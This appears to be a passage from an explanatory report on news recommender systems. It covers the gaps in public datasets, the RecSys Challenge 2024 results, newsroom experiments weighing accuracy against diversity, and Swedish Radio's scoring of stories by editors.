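MIND and EB-NeRD include only people with at least five clicks during a set period, so they leave out the occasional visitors whom a public broadcaster may most want to reach. MIND contains no information about who its readers were. EB-NeRD gives a gender for about 7% of readers and an age group for 3%, too few to check whether a model serves different groups equally well.

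Six weeks is also too short to observe whether a recommender makes anyone better informed or more tolerant. Ekstra Bladet chose a period without an election because unusual events could distort readers' behaviour. That makes the data cleaner for predicting clicks, but it leaves out the weeks when a newsroom would most want to know how its recommender handles politics.

### How datasets steer research, and what law could change

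Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek examined 171 technical papers from 2022 to 2024 that built and tested a news recommender. MIND appeared in 98 of them, or 57%. The next most common public dataset, from the Norwegian newspaper Adresseavisen, appeared in 31. EB-NeRD, which was new, appeared in 9.

Publishers seldom train their live systems on these datasets, because readers behave differently on each site, but they do adopt methods that researchers developed using the data. Ekstra Bladet, for example, trained NRMS on its own clicks. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek compare this to following a published recipe with one's own ingredients. A method that needs viewpoint labels is unlikely to become popular if no public dataset includes them.

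Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires states to actively safeguard a diversity of views in the media, and van Drunen and Vrijenhoek argue that this duty now extends to the conditions for building good recommenders. Current European Union law does little to make better data available. The Data Governance Act exempts public broadcasters from its rules on sharing data. The Digital Services Act lets researchers obtain data from large platforms to study the risks they pose, but probably not to build alternatives. The EU has also offered €8 million for a "media data space" in which organisations can share data voluntarily. But pooling clicks from many sites would not produce a good training set, because each site's layout and ranking influence what people click.

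Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek therefore suggest public service media as a source of datasets, because they have varied content, their own recommenders and a duty to inform everyone. These organisations could publish datasets voluntarily or with state support, though they are regulated mainly at the national level. Researchers would need more than one dataset, since political parties, issues and social groups differ between countries and change over time.

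This is a good remedy for missing labels, but it would not remove the bias towards the old ranking, because a better-labelled dataset would still record responses to the stories the broadcaster had chosen to display. To reduce that bias, the broadcaster would also have to place some stories at random and record where they appeared.

### The RecSys Challenge 2024

The RecSys Challenge is an annual competition held with the ACM Conference on Recommender Systems. Ekstra Bladet hosted it in 2024, using EB-NeRD. According to ACM RecSys' *RecSys Challenge 2024* page, the competition would investigate whether recommenders "resonate with editorial values". Kruse, Lindskow and colleagues (2024) gave their paper *RecSys Challenge 2024* the subtitle "Balancing Accuracy and Editorial Values in News Recommendations".

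Editorial values had no influence on who won the competition. Teams had to predict which article in a short list a reader would click, and were ranked by AUC. The organisers calculated other measures for every entry, but these didn't affect the ranking.

For those other measures, they created 200,000 artificial visits, each offering the same 250 new articles, which no reader had seen yet. They reported intra-list diversity, coverage (the share of the articles that a model recommended to anyone), novelty, serendipity, and the mix of categories and sentiment. The table gives some of the results that Kruse and colleagues' paper on the dataset reports for individual models. The top two teams each combined several models.

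| Model | AUC | Diversity | Coverage | News | Sport | Auto-generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner: Transformer | 0.886 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 13.0% | 31.0% | 0.7% |
| Winner: LightGBM | 0.882 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 40.3% | 26.1% | 4.3% |
| Winner: CatBoost | 0.881 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 45.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% |
| Runner-up: CatBoost | 0.879 | 0.71 | 0.15 | 9.1% | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| Runner-up: HUIM | 0.873 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.6% | 31.9% | 33.0% |
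| NRMS | 0.610 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 10.2% | 26.5% | 44.6% |
| Random choice | 0.500 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 16.0% | 16.8% | 38.0% |

The winning team's three models were almost equally accurate, yet one recommended three and a half times as much news as another. An editor would probably have preferred CatBoost to the Transformer, because it recommended far more news and a more diverse selection with an AUC only 0.006 lower, but the Transformer was the better model under the competition's rules. The runner-up's HUIM model recommended almost no news, and software had generated a third of the articles it selected.

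Accurate models did not consistently neglect news. Across the 32 best entries, news made up 16.8% of recommendations, about the same as under random choice, while sport made up 25.2%, compared with 16.8% under random choice. Sport's share was 6.3 percentage points lower in recommendations to women than in those to men. The organisers ran each model only once, and teams prepared their data differently, so small differences mean little. The AUC and the other figures were also calculated on different lists of articles, so they don't show whether readers would have clicked the selections with more news.

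Kruse and colleagues say they left editorial goals out of the scoring because researchers don't yet know enough about how the available measures relate to socially relevant outcomes. The difficulties with RADio make that caution reasonable. But the organisers had no evidence that AUC was related to those outcomes either, and they based the scoring entirely on it.

*Recommendations for the Recommenders* (Heitz, Inel and Vrijenhoek, 2024) describes a competition entry that tried to put diversity first. It used a "random walk", which moves from a reader to an article they clicked, then to other people who clicked it, and then to something else those people read. To favour less popular articles, it divides the chance of reaching each one by the square of its number of clicks. The entry scored an AUC of 0.5005, no better than guessing. The competition's lists averaged only about eleven articles,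 and the walk often reached none of them. When that happened, the software put the newest article first.

Heitz and colleagues read the results as a clear trade-off between accuracy and goals such as diversity. Their own entry is weak evidence for this because its scores for diversity (0.75), novelty (11.1) and serendipity (0.81) are almost identical to those of random choice, which mainly shows that the method did not suit the task. Ekstra Bladet's baseline model beat it on AUC (0.568) and diversity (0.84). Heitz and colleagues make a stronger criticism of the rules, which is that teams have little incentive to pursue a goal that cannot improve their ranking. They recommend separate leaderboards for other goals and live tests of the best entries, which the 2017 competition included.

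### Accuracy and diversity in later studies

Two later studies measured how much accuracy a model loses when its lists must also meet a content target. Heitz, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Informfully Recommenders*, tested D-RDW, the recommender mentioned earlier that steers its lists towards a chosen distribution. They asked for lists in which 15% of articles mentioned governing parties, 15% opposition parties, 15% both, 15% other parties and 40% no parties. A list that meets this target exactly has a Gini index of 0.250 across the five groups.

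| Model | MIND: AUC | MIND: party Gini | EB-NeRD: AUC | EB-NeRD: party Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRMS | 0.626 | 0.896 | 0.549 | 0.880 |
| D-RDW | 0.511 | 0.250 | 0.554 | 0.250 |
| Random choice | 0.498 | 0.897 | 0.500 | 0.873 |

D-RDW met the target on both datasets. On MIND it was far less accurate than NRMS and barely better than chance, but on EB-NeRD it was slightly more accurate than NRMS. A researcher who used only one of these datasets could conclude that political balance removes nearly all of a recommender's accuracy, or none of it, depending on the dataset. The AUC figures don't show how many readers would click on the balanced list, because they are based on the scores that each model gave to articles, whereas the Gini figures are based on the final list of 20.

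The same study applied re-rankers to the output of NRMS and two similar models. One re-ranker, Greedy-KL, also met the party target exactly. Heitz and colleagues present their AUC figures as evidence that the re-ranked lists remain relevant to readers, but they did not recalculate AUC after re-ranking. Re-ranking would be the easiest option to add for a newsroom that already has a click-trained model, but the study does not report how much it reduces accuracy.

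Ekstra Bladet's researchers tried a simpler adjustment. Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*, correct the predicted probability of a click on each article according to its category:

adjusted probability ∝ predicted probability × (target share of category ÷ model's current share)

NAILS adjusts a model's article probabilities towards a target share for each category, without retraining the model. If the model gives sport 40% of its total probability and the target is 20%, NAILS halves every sports article's probability, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. It then blends the adjusted and original probabilities using a weight, λ.

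The researchers tried two targets on EB-NeRD. The first, an equal share for every category, generally lowered AUC. The second was the mix of categories in the lists of candidate articles, which they treat as an approximation of editors' intentions. Moving towards this mix raised AUC, but NAILS did not move the recommendations very far. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between readers' top ten articles and the editorial mix, which would be 0 for a perfect match, fell from 3.80 to 3.42 at best. An older method, CaliRec, reduced it to 0.50 and also improved AUC, though its recommendations covered fewer of the available articles (85%, against 92% for NAILS).

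This is encouraging for editors, since it suggests that an editorial target need not reduce predicted clicks. It doesn't establish that readers prefer the editors' mix, because the readers in the data were choosing from lists with that mix, and the adjustment may simply have corrected a fault in the model. The target also doesn't account for which stories are important. A recommender could match it across all readers while giving one person only sport and another only politics.

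### Building a live recommender from published research

Higley and colleagues' POPROX newsletter, live since January 2025, is a practical test of this research. The team had no click data of its own at first, so it trained NRMS on MIND and applied it to Associated Press stories. Higley and colleagues report that this worked "well enough to get us started", though the model seems to favour some topics over others. Many models that used more information than headlines were unsuitable because they had learned a separate code for each article in a fixed dataset, and a newsletter needs to recommend new stories every day.

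New subscribers also needed a way to state their interests. Commercial news apps commonly offer this, but the team found no research on news recommenders that used stated preferences, probably because public datasets don't contain any. POPROX asks subscribers to rate 14 topics on a five-point scale. NRMS takes only headlines as input, so the team gives it a written definition of each topic as if it were a headline. The team then calculates interest and disinterest separately and subtracts one from the other. Few offline measures can show whether the resulting list matches subscribers' stated interests, so the team relies largely on judging the recommendations by eye, which it calls "taste-testing".

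Researchers have published re-rankers for editorial values such as diversity, fairness and reducing bias, but these proved hard to combine because each reorders the same list and can undo another's changes. Clicks were also a poor guide to satisfaction, because many subscribers read the headlines in the email without opening an article. The team added short weekly surveys, but few people answered them.

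POPROX is one small, non-commercial newsletter, and a large publisher with years of its own data would have an easier start. But some of the obstacles come from how researchers evaluate recommenders. Higley and colleagues would like to divide the newsletter into sections, though they hesitate because standard offline measures assume a single ranked list, and researchers who use the platform would lose familiar tools.

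## Experiments with real readers: what happened when rankings were changed

Unlike recorded clicks, an experiment can show how people would respond to a different page, because the researchers decide who sees which ranking. *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection* (2026) describes an experiment that measured how an article's position, political stance and displayed number of likes affected people's choice of political news. Articles at the top received 17.8% of clicks and those at the bottom 7.8%. Likes made a bigger difference, with 21% of clicks going to articles with the highest counts and 7.2% to those with the lowest. It is unclear whether people browsing a real news site would react as strongly.

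Tests on live sites can also show whether a recommender leads people to read more or only shifts their clicks from one part of the page to another. Holzleitner and colleagues, who reviewed two decades of such tests, describe one from 2010 with 10,000 users of Google News. A new recommender raised the click-through rate of its own recommendations by 30%, but the rate for the home page as a whole did not rise, so the extra clicks had apparently come from other parts of the page. However, people visited the site 14% more often.

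Most of the tests in that review measured success mainly by clicks. One exception was a test at Het Financieele Dagblad (FD), a Dutch financial newspaper.

### FD's recommender and the editors' front page

Lu, Dumitrache and Graus (2020), in *Beyond Optimizing for Clicks*, report two studies of the recommender they worked on at FD. The newspaper wanted the recommender to surprise readers, offer them fresh news, make their reading more diverse and bring more of the newspaper's articles to someone's attention. The researchers measured surprise as serendipity, which combines a high predicted chance of a click with a difference from the reader's past reading. They measured freshness as "dynamism", the share of articles in a list that were not in the previous version. They measured diversity as intra-list diversity, and attention to more articles as coverage, the share of a day's articles that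 appear in the lists.

The first study ran throughout August and involved 115 readers. A model, retrained every night on the previous week's clicks, ranked articles for each reader. Each reader's top five appeared in a box on the front page, and the researchers compared these with the five stories editors highlighted for everyone.

| Measure | Editors' five | Recommender's five |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity of sections | 0.60 | 0.74 |
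| Diversity of content | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Diversity of authors | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Dynamism, compared whenever editors changed their list | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Coverage for one reader | 30% | 12% |
| Coverage for all readers together | 30% | 77% |

FD published about 70 articles a day. The editors' list featured about 21 of them over the day, while a typical reader's personal list featured about eight. Those eight varied so much between readers that about 54 articles reached at least one person's top five. Personal lists therefore gave more articles a prominent place overall, but each reader saw fewer of them there.

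Lu and colleagues also compared what the 115 people read in August with what they had read in July, before the recommender existed. The diversity of sections in their daily reading rose from 0.48 to 0.51, and the share of articles that at least one of them clicked rose from 76% to 82%. Diversity of content fell slightly. The study had no control group, so it cannot establish the researchers' conclusion that the recommender steered people towards more diverse reading. The news may have been more varied in August. The new boxes on the front page may also have led people to click more, and more clicks tend to cover more articles whatever the recommender does.

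### How four values became one

For the second study, the team wanted to build an editorial value into the ranking. In the Dutch and Swiss interview study mentioned earlier, FD was the participant that had narrowed its list to fresh content and surprise. Its developers, data scientists and journalists had chosen these two together.

The team then dropped surprise as well, because it did not want to show readers poor rankings and judged freshness to be feasible and low-risk. Diversity and coverage were difficult in practice because the team's formula scored one article at a time, while the diversity of a list depends on all the articles in it. Fetching the extra scores would have made pages load noticeably more slowly. The team could probably have avoided this by re-ranking readers' lists, which FD already calculated at least once an hour and stored, but that would have taken more engineering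 than a formula that needs only an article's publication time.

Three of the four values therefore had a measure but no weight in the ranking, and the fourth changed its meaning along the way. Dynamism had been a property of lists, namely how much they changed between updates. In the ranking formula it became a property of single articles:

recency score = 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + log(1 + hours from the start of the test to publication))

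The team combined this score with the model's prediction, weighting the two equally (λ = 0.5). A list of five reports on the same company's results could score well on recency if all five were new.

### Did freshness cost accuracy?

The second study ran from 25 November to 4 December 2019. FD randomly assigned 1,108 readers to the original ranking or the one with recency added. Dynamism, which is 1 when every article in a list is new, rose from 0.946 to 0.980, so the lists changed almost completely even without the adjustment. Serendipity and diversity also rose slightly. The team found no statistically significant difference in accuracy, which it measured with NDCG in the three places where recommendations appeared.

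| Place on the site | Original ranking | With recency |
|---|---|---|
| Box with articles from the last 24 hours | 0.537 | 0.557 |
| "Missed last week" row | 0.547 | 0.534 |
| Page listing all recommendations | 0.498 | 0.474 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that designing for several interests at once "need not be a tradeoff". This holds at most for the case they studied. Recency is an editorial value, but publishers also have a commercial reason to want it, because people visit news sites to find out what is new. Aftenposten gives recency a fifth of the weight in a formula otherwise based on clicks. A ranking that favoured long investigations or unfamiliar political views would have been a harder test.

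The adjustment may also have been weaker than a weight of one half suggests. If the team used the formula as published, with natural logarithms, an article that appeared an hour into the test scored 0.41 and one that appeared a day into it scored 0.76. An article from the end of the third day scored 0.81 and one from the end of the tenth scored 0.85, so a week's difference in age changed the blended score by less than 0.02. The model's prediction would then have determined most of the order, as it did before.

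The accuracy figures don't rule out a loss. Recency could change the ranking least in the box, where every article was less than a day old, and most on the full page, where accuracy was about 5% lower. That difference may be due to chance, but a result that is not statistically significant doesn't prove that two versions are equal. Suppose that readers click ten articles each on average, with a standard deviation of 15. With 554 people in each group, the margin of error for the difference is about 18% of the average, so a test could easily miss a 10% loss. With 28,000 in each group, as at Aftenposten, the margin is about 2.5%. A newsroom that wants to show that promoting a value doesn't reduce accuracy or clicks has to decide in advance how large a loss it would accept, then recruit enough readers to rule out a larger one.

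NDCG also measures only how near the top the clicked articles were, so it would have stayed the same if everyone had clicked half as often in the same places. Lu and colleagues say they steered readers to fresher articles, but they measured dynamism in what the rankings contained, not in what people read.

The participants were loyal readers who had volunteered, and they might have tolerated changes that would put off an occasional visitor. FD was testing other changes to its front page at the same time, and traffic is usually low in August and December.

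The study does provide evidence that offline tests can overestimate how well a recommender will do. Its recommender had an NDCG of 0.71 on recorded clicks but only about 0.5 in live use. Holzleitner and colleagues describe an experiment with the opposite result at the Swiss site swissinfo.ch, where the offline test considerably underestimated the recommender's performance.

### Editors against an algorithm at a German news site

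FD compared two versions of a recommender, while a larger experiment in Germany compared a recommender with editors. *The Editor and the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021) reports the German test, which ran from December 2017 to May 2018 on the home page of a news site with more than 20 million visitors a month, no paywall and mostly advertising income. Each visit randomly showed either the editors' order or a version in which an algorithm filled the fourth position. The algorithm chose from about 80 articles that editors had already put on the page, and typically moved its choice up ten places.

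The recommender used the method Google News had tested in 2010. It used a reader's past clicks and what other people were currently reading to estimate how likely the reader was to click on articles in each of several hundred narrow categories. It then picked an article from the category with the highest estimate.

Across all visits, the algorithm's choices received 1.1% fewer clicks than the editors', but when the researchers compared visits by the same person under the two versions, the algorithm's choices received about 4% more. The first comparison includes many people who came only once, for whom the algorithm had no data. Editors did better with readers who had made up to three earlier visits, and the algorithm did better from about the fifth. For readers with 50 visits, the algorithm's lead was 18.5%, and further data added little.

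The algorithm's data also went out of date quickly. For the first six days of January 2018, a programming error stopped it from receiving new data about individual readers, and its selections received 11% fewer clicks than the editors'. Its results also worsened when the news was surprising, for political stories on days of unexpected developments in the talks to form a German government, and for sport when German athletes won gold medals at the Winter Olympics. Editors can recognise that such a story is important before anyone has clicked on it.

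These results suggest using the algorithm for regular readers on ordinary days and relying on editors otherwise. The journal version, *The Editor and the Algorithm* (Peukert, Sen and Claussen, 2024), estimates that the best combination could increase clicks by up to 13%. This figure is calculated from the experiment, and a newsroom would have to test it. In an interview about an early version of the research, Sen said that recommenders did not bring the 40% or 50% rise in engagement that some researchers had expected (Aeppel, *New Research Examines Algorithms vs Editors*).

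### Why studies disagree about variety

The German researchers also found that the algorithm narrowed people's reading. They measured this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use to measure market concentration. The index adds up the squares of each category's percentage share of a person's clicks, so someone who clicked on only one category would score 10,000. For clicks on the fourth position, the index was 6% higher when the algorithm filled that position. The average was about 7,500, roughly the score of someone with 85% of clicks in one category and 15% in another. For that person, a 6% increase would mean going from 85% to about 88%.

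The narrowing grew as people returned to the site, and it was stronger among those whose reading had been narrow before the experiment. But the fourth position received only about 3% of the site's clicks, so the effect on a person's overall reading was probably much smaller. The trial's registry entry, *The Editor vs. the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2019), lists the distribution of reading across categories as one of its questions. However, its citation dates from the year after the experiment ended, so it can't show that the researchers chose this measure before they saw the data.

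At FD, by contrast, people's reading became more diverse by section after the recommender arrived. The systems' designs partly explain the difference. The German algorithm was designed to find a reader's favourite category, so more clicks in fewer categories is roughly what one would expect if it worked. FD's model used 60 pieces of information about articles and readers, of which authors and topic tags were among the most influential. Its lists were less diverse in authors than the editors' lists, but more diverse in sections. A recommender can narrow one aspect of reading while widening another, and each team would have reached a less clear conclusion using the other's measure.

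The German experiment is better evidence about cause because it compared the same people under both versions during the same period, whereas FD compared two months. However, the German experiment tested only a single position on one site. FD's test lasted a month, which may be too short to detect a narrowing that builds up over many visits.

Aftenposten's test of personalisation seems to support FD. Readers in the personalised group saw 245 different articles on an average day and clicked 229 of them. The other group saw 142 and clicked 128. Clicks were also spread slightly more evenly across sections, with the Gini index falling from 0.552 to 0.542. Holzleitner and colleagues take this as a sign that subscribers will be better informed in the long term.

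However, these figures pool the clicks of some 28,000 people in each group. Suppose everyone reads one article about politics and one about sport. If half of them switch to two articles about politics and the other half to two about sport, the pooled figures for sections stay the same, though nobody reads about both any more. Personalisation almost automatically increases the number of different articles a group sees, because its members no longer get the same list. On average, readers in Aftenposten's personalised group clicked only 1.2% more articles than those in the other group.

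One of the newspaper's measures describes individual readers. On average, popular articles made up 84.0% of a person's clicks in the personalised group and 87.6% in the other, so readers moved slightly away from the biggest stories. That doesn't show whether they read about more subjects, because someone who replaces a popular political story with a little-read football report may be reading more narrowly than before. The analysis also left out the positions that editors filled by hand, which carried much of the news that everyone saw.

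*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses a trial at The Washington Post involving 37,561 people who used the site's search between 1 October and 7 November 2024. Some saw conventional results, while others saw the same kind of results below an AI-written answer citing up to five articles. Both groups searched the same stock of articles. The study reports that the AI answers spread readers' collective attention more widely and increased the reading they had in common. Diversity and common ground may be easier to combine than the theory of fragmentation suggests, at least when people come with a question.

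The newspaper changed the proportion of readers assigned to the AI answers from day to day, and the groups differed slightly in their earlier behaviour. Adjusting for this hardly altered the results. The trial also coincided with the American presidential election, when many people were probably searching for the same subjects anyway.

### Effects on tolerance and political participation

In *Benefits of Diverse News Recommendations for Democracy*, Heitz, Lischka and colleagues (2022) tested whether more varied reading changes how people behave as citizens, the effect that would matter most to supporters of normative diversity. They ran the study in German-speaking Switzerland with an app that combined articles from six news outlets and hid each article's source. The final sample was 151 people who used the app for five weeks. A control group of 88 saw the newest articles first, 35 people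 saw articles that matched their own political position, and 28 saw a selection from across the political spectrum with slightly more from the centre. The researchers based this last selection on the participatory model of democracy.

The researchers placed people on the spectrum by asking them more than 20 questions about political issues. They placed each article by the average position of the people in the control group who read it, giving triple weight to those who liked it. The label therefore described an article's audience more directly than its content, but a check of 100 articles found that most fitted their assigned political camp.

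The rankings changed what people read. On the researchers' scale, the average distance between readers and their articles was 0.21 in the matched group, 0.35 in the control group and 0.43 in the diverse group. But readers didn't notice, and all three groups gave similar answers when asked how varied, impartial and useful the news had been. Political participation and self-rated political knowledge did not differ between groups either.

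The data don't show that diverse news made readers in general more tolerant. Heitz and colleagues report that people in the diverse group agreed more strongly that they could relate to opinions different from their own, especially if they were conservative, and see this as a sign that diverse recommendations could reduce polarisation. But their statistical model lets the effect vary with political position, and the figure they report for the diverse group describes the most conservative readers, whose estimated gain over the control group is 1.4 points on a five-point scale. The gain shrinks towards the middle and reverses among liberals, reaching a loss of 1.1 points at the most liberal end. With 28 people in the group, neither extreme is a reliable estimate.

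The study also measured tolerance by agreement with a single statement. It did so only at the end, so the groups may have differed from the start. People who saw only news that matched their views also tended to be more tolerant than the control group, which is hard to explain if exposure to opposing views had increased tolerance.

In 2023 the group turned to the deliberative model in another user study, *Deliberative Diversity for News Recommendations* (Heitz, Lischka and colleagues). *It ain't easy*, by another team (Mattis, Masur and colleagues, 2025), tested two measures that matter most under the critical model. The researchers showed 715 people in the Netherlands news feeds with a low or high level of activating language and a low, medium or high presence of minority voices, with about 120 people in each of the six combinations. They then measured support for policies, tolerance of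 political outcomes and of other groups, and willingness to take part in politics. Once they accounted for people's backgrounds and existing attitudes, the effects were very small at best.

The most extreme feeds may also have reduced satisfaction. *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders* (Meese and Herbertson, 2025) quotes the Dutch team's conclusion that readers had a "limited appetite for extreme versions" of recommenders based on critical ideals. This is a warning to newsrooms that would maximise activation and alternative voices, but it doesn't show that readers object to moderate changes.

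The Dutch experiment is the stronger evidence on short-term effects because its groups were much larger. It does not refute the Swiss result, since it varied tone and minority voices instead of political distance, and its single session gave people little time to change their minds. Together, the two studies give publishers no good reason to promise that a more diverse feed will make readers more tolerant or more active.

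Stronger evidence may come from social media, where researchers can change more of what people see each day. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested several rankings through a browser extension that rearranged volunteers' feeds. One added posts from factual news sources on subjects already in the user's feed, until they made up about 15% of it. Others raised "bridging" posts, which are meant to appeal across political divides, or lowered toxic ones. The study reports less polarisation without a loss of engagement. The researchers registered their survey measures in advance, which makes it less likely that they picked favourable results afterwards. However, a home page of professional news has less toxic material to demote, so a newsroom can't expect the same benefit from re-ranking its own stories.

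### What editorial values cost in engagement

The Swiss experiment also found no significant difference in app use between the diverse and matched groups, but this doesn't rule out that political diversity reduces use. People used the app for an average of 6.7 hours over five weeks, with individuals ranging from less than one hour to 68. With so much variation, the groups' averages would have had to differ by about four hours for a standard test to detect the difference.

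The result is weaker still because of how the researchers selected their final sample. They began with 265 people but sent the final survey invitation only to those who had used the app for at least three hours or had rated many articles. If they divided the participants as planned, 66% of the matched group and 53% of the diverse group reached the final sample. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but anyone who disliked the diverse feed and soon stopped using the app would have been missing from the comparison.

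The German experiment allows a rough estimate of how many clicks a site loses by leaving a decision to editors. Among readers whose visits could be compared, the editors' choice for the fourth position attracted about 4% fewer clicks than the algorithm's. As that position accounted for 3% of the site's clicks, the loss came to about 0.1% of the total, leaving aside any effect on other positions. Claussen and colleagues also estimated that if an algorithm arranged the whole page and achieved the same percentage gain everywhere, the site would earn about $18,000 a month in extra advertising revenue, against $7,200 for a data scientist. For a site of that size, this is a modest amount to give up to keep editors in charge.

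The site's editors watched their audience figures closely and favoured the kinds of article that attracted the most page views, so the experiment compared two ways of finding popular stories. It didn't measure how many clicks a site loses by following editorial values. An editor who ignored clicks and chose the council budget story would probably have lost more.

A more direct estimate comes from the Japanese app Gunosy, where giving prominence to high-quality articles reduced article clicks by 3% to 4%, though advertising sales rose. At FD, where the added value was close to what readers already wanted, any loss was too small for the test to detect. The loss from promoting a value probably depends on how far the value departs from readers' existing habits and how much weight it gets. A newsroom could test this by giving different weights to different groups of readers, increasing in steps.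 None of these trials did this with an editorial value on a live news site.

These experiments also ended too soon to measure whether readers keep subscribing, the outcome that matters most to a newspaper with subscribers. Aftenposten, for example, has not yet measured whether personalisation affects cancellations. POPROX, the American research newsletter, could make longer experiments easier for academics. Higley and colleagues explain that its subscribers have already agreed to take part in research, so a team with a new ranking doesn't need to recruit readers or build an app. The newsletter has no commercial aims, but it still has to keep its subscribers, and a ranking that bored them would eventually increase the number who leave.

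## Swedish Radio and other systems that score each story for public value

The team at Het Financieele Dagblad ended up giving weight only to freshness, which its software could calculate from an article's publication time. Swedish Radio (Sveriges Radio), a public broadcaster, wanted its ranking to reflect values that software cannot calculate that way, so it asked its editors to rate every news story before publication. The ratings determine how prominently the story appears in the broadcaster's app and on its websites.

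### How Swedish Radio scores a story

Swedish Radio has about 40 news playlists: a national one, 26 local ones, several for subjects such as sport and science, and around ten in languages other than Swedish. Editors used to order the stories in all of them by hand throughout the day. Olle Zachrison, then the broadcaster's head of digital news development, described the new system in 2020. Reporters file each story as an audio clip, usually one or two minutes long, and the editor on duty gives it three ratings.

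The first is for magnitude. The story that dominates the day is "extraordinary". Exclusives, major events and socially important news that concerns many people are "large". An average story with new and relevant information is "standard", and a narrower or more amusing one is "light".

The editor then rates how well the story meets what the broadcaster calls "SR values", by considering whether it

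- comes from an area or community that rarely gets coverage;
- includes the distinctive voices of people whom the news affects;
- has a reporter on location;
- conveys strong emotions;
- uses sound to tell the story compellingly;
- grew out of a dialogue with listeners.

The last rating is for life span. Traffic news and sport usually get a short one, investigations and in-depth analysis get a long one, and everything else gets a standard one.

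Software combines the ratings into a score, which starts to fall as soon as the story goes out. In Zachrison's example, an important story starts with 25 points, enough to lead the list on a normal day. A couple of hours later, a new story with average ratings will overtake it.

The numbers in this example are invented, except for the 25 points. Suppose a large story gets 15 points, a standard story gets 8, and each SR value it meets adds 2. Scores fall by 6 points an hour, or by 3 if the story has a long life span. At 08:00 the newsroom publishes a large story about the closure of a maternity ward. It meets five SR values, so it starts with 25 points. At 10:00 the newsroom publishes a standard story about school buses, which meets three values and starts with 14.

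| Time | Maternity ward, standard life span | Maternity ward, long life span | School buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | 25 | 25 | – |
| 09:00 | 19 | 22 | – |
| 10:00 | 13 | 19 | 14 |
| 11:00 | 7 | 16 | 8 |

With a standard life span, the maternity story loses the lead to the bus story at 10:00 by one point. It would have kept the lead with a long life span, or if the bus story had met only two SR values. An editor's opinion on whether a story about buses conveys strong emotions could therefore decide which story comes first.

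Because scores fall at a steady rate here, points can be converted into minutes, and each SR value is worth 20 minutes of freshness. If scores fell twice as fast, each value would be worth only 10 minutes, even though the points for public service stayed the same. Choosing the rate of decay therefore also means choosing how much the SR values count.

Zachrison reported an early difficulty: local newsrooms rated most stories as "standard". In the illustration, standard stories that meet between two and four SR values start with 12 to 16 points. Any such story outranks every other such story that is more than 40 minutes older, so the list differs little from one that puts the newest story first. Swedish Radio had chosen, defined and weighted its values, but they could have little influence on the order until editors used more of the scale.

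### What changed in the newsroom

In September 2020 the local newsrooms began letting the software order their playlists. According to Zachrison, this saved a significant amount of time, which editors could spend on headlines and storytelling, and made the order depend less on who was on duty. The ratings also led editors to discuss, for example, why an investigation that had taken months was only "standard" and whether they could develop it into something "large". The broadcaster's own evaluation found that reporters were leaving the office more often.

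Zachrison was describing a project he was responsible for, but outside research supports the last point. *From algorithmic value to journalistic practice* (2026) is based on an ethnographic study, in which researchers observed people at work at Swedish Radio between 2018 and 2023. After Swedish Radio introduced the system, reporters spent less time at their desks and used sound more creatively. The ratings encouraged them to make news that gave listeners a sense of place and presence. The study concludes that the system affected the organisation mainly through its categories and the data they produced, and less through sorting stories.

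*Managing Public Service* (Rolandsson, Widholm and Rahm-Skågeby, 2022), which drew on observations and interviews with managers, reports that managers had come to see the ratings as a way to learn more about how the organisation worked, make its activities easier to audit and standardise how newsrooms judged news. They had not planned these uses. By the time the system was running in local newsrooms, however, Zachrison was presenting standardisation as one of its purposes, telling the Hamburg Media School in an interview that the 26 local stations could not have completely different ideas of what made a story important. Local editors still do the rating, because they know their audiences and are less likely to favour news from the capital, but they work from common checklists.

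Besides the ratings, reporters faced pressure from managers. Torbjörn Rolandsson's dissertation on the broadcaster's playlists (2023) describes managers urging journalists to make clips shorter, more direct and richer in background sound, because they thought online listeners were easily distracted. An ethnography can show that these pressures coincided, but it can't measure how much of the change came from each.

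### Success or distortion?

Swedish Radio rated stories partly so that reporters would adapt to the ratings, which is the behaviour Goodhart's law usually warns about. The broadcaster wanted to hear from more people in more places, and a reporter who visits a neglected suburb to earn a better rating serves that aim. Listeners benefit even if the story ends up in the same position as before. By this standard the system succeeded, and re-ranking a fixed stock of stories could not have achieved the same result.

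Reporters can satisfy some criteria more easily than others without doing better journalism. "On location" and "rarely covered" describe what the reporter did, but "strong emotions" and compelling sound describe the finished clip, and a reporter can add street noise or a tearful quotation without finding out anything new. Rolandsson found that the line between public service and commercial news work often blurred in practice, for example in the demand for appealing sounds. The broadcaster still differed from most commercial media in using editors' ratings to automate its playlists, rather than relying on audience data.

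Rewarding emotion also implies a view of democracy closer to the critical model than to the deliberative one. That is a defensible choice for a broadcaster that wants "more voices and more powerful stories", but an editor ticking a box may not realise they are favouring one model over the other.

The list also leaves out some valuable work. A story that a reporter produces by spending three months at a desk comparing council contracts might meet only one of the six SR values. In the illustration, it would start with 17 points if it was large, 8 fewer than the maternity story. With a long life span it would catch up after two hours and 40 minutes, but by then many people would have listened and moved on. Accuracy and impartiality earn no points either. Presumably every story must meet those standards before publication, but extra fact-checking doesn't raise a story's ranking.

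So the change was probably a success for some values and a distortion for others, and the ratings alone can't show which is which. They become even less reliable when managers use them for auditing, because an editor who knows that head office counts stories with a reporter on location has a reason to rate generously. Editors can also change a story's ratings if they dislike its position, as Zachrison explained to the Hamburg Media School. This keeps editors in control, but a rating may then reflect where they wanted the story to appear more than their judgment of it. A separate button for moving stories would avoid this problem.

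The Fix's *What can newsrooms learn from Swedish Radio AI strategy?* (2024), an interview with Zachrison, reports that 33 newsrooms were using the ratings and that Swedish Radio had analysed 32,600 clips. Those with both high news value and high SR values had 30% to 40% more listening. This should reassure anyone who fears that public service drives audiences away, but it does not show that people prefer such stories, because high ratings also move a clip up the list, and a high position probably attracts listeners by itself, as it does clicks. Swedish Radio could separate the effect of position from listeners' preferences by placing some clips at random for a while. Even that would not show whether listeners were better informed.

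### Asking the audience

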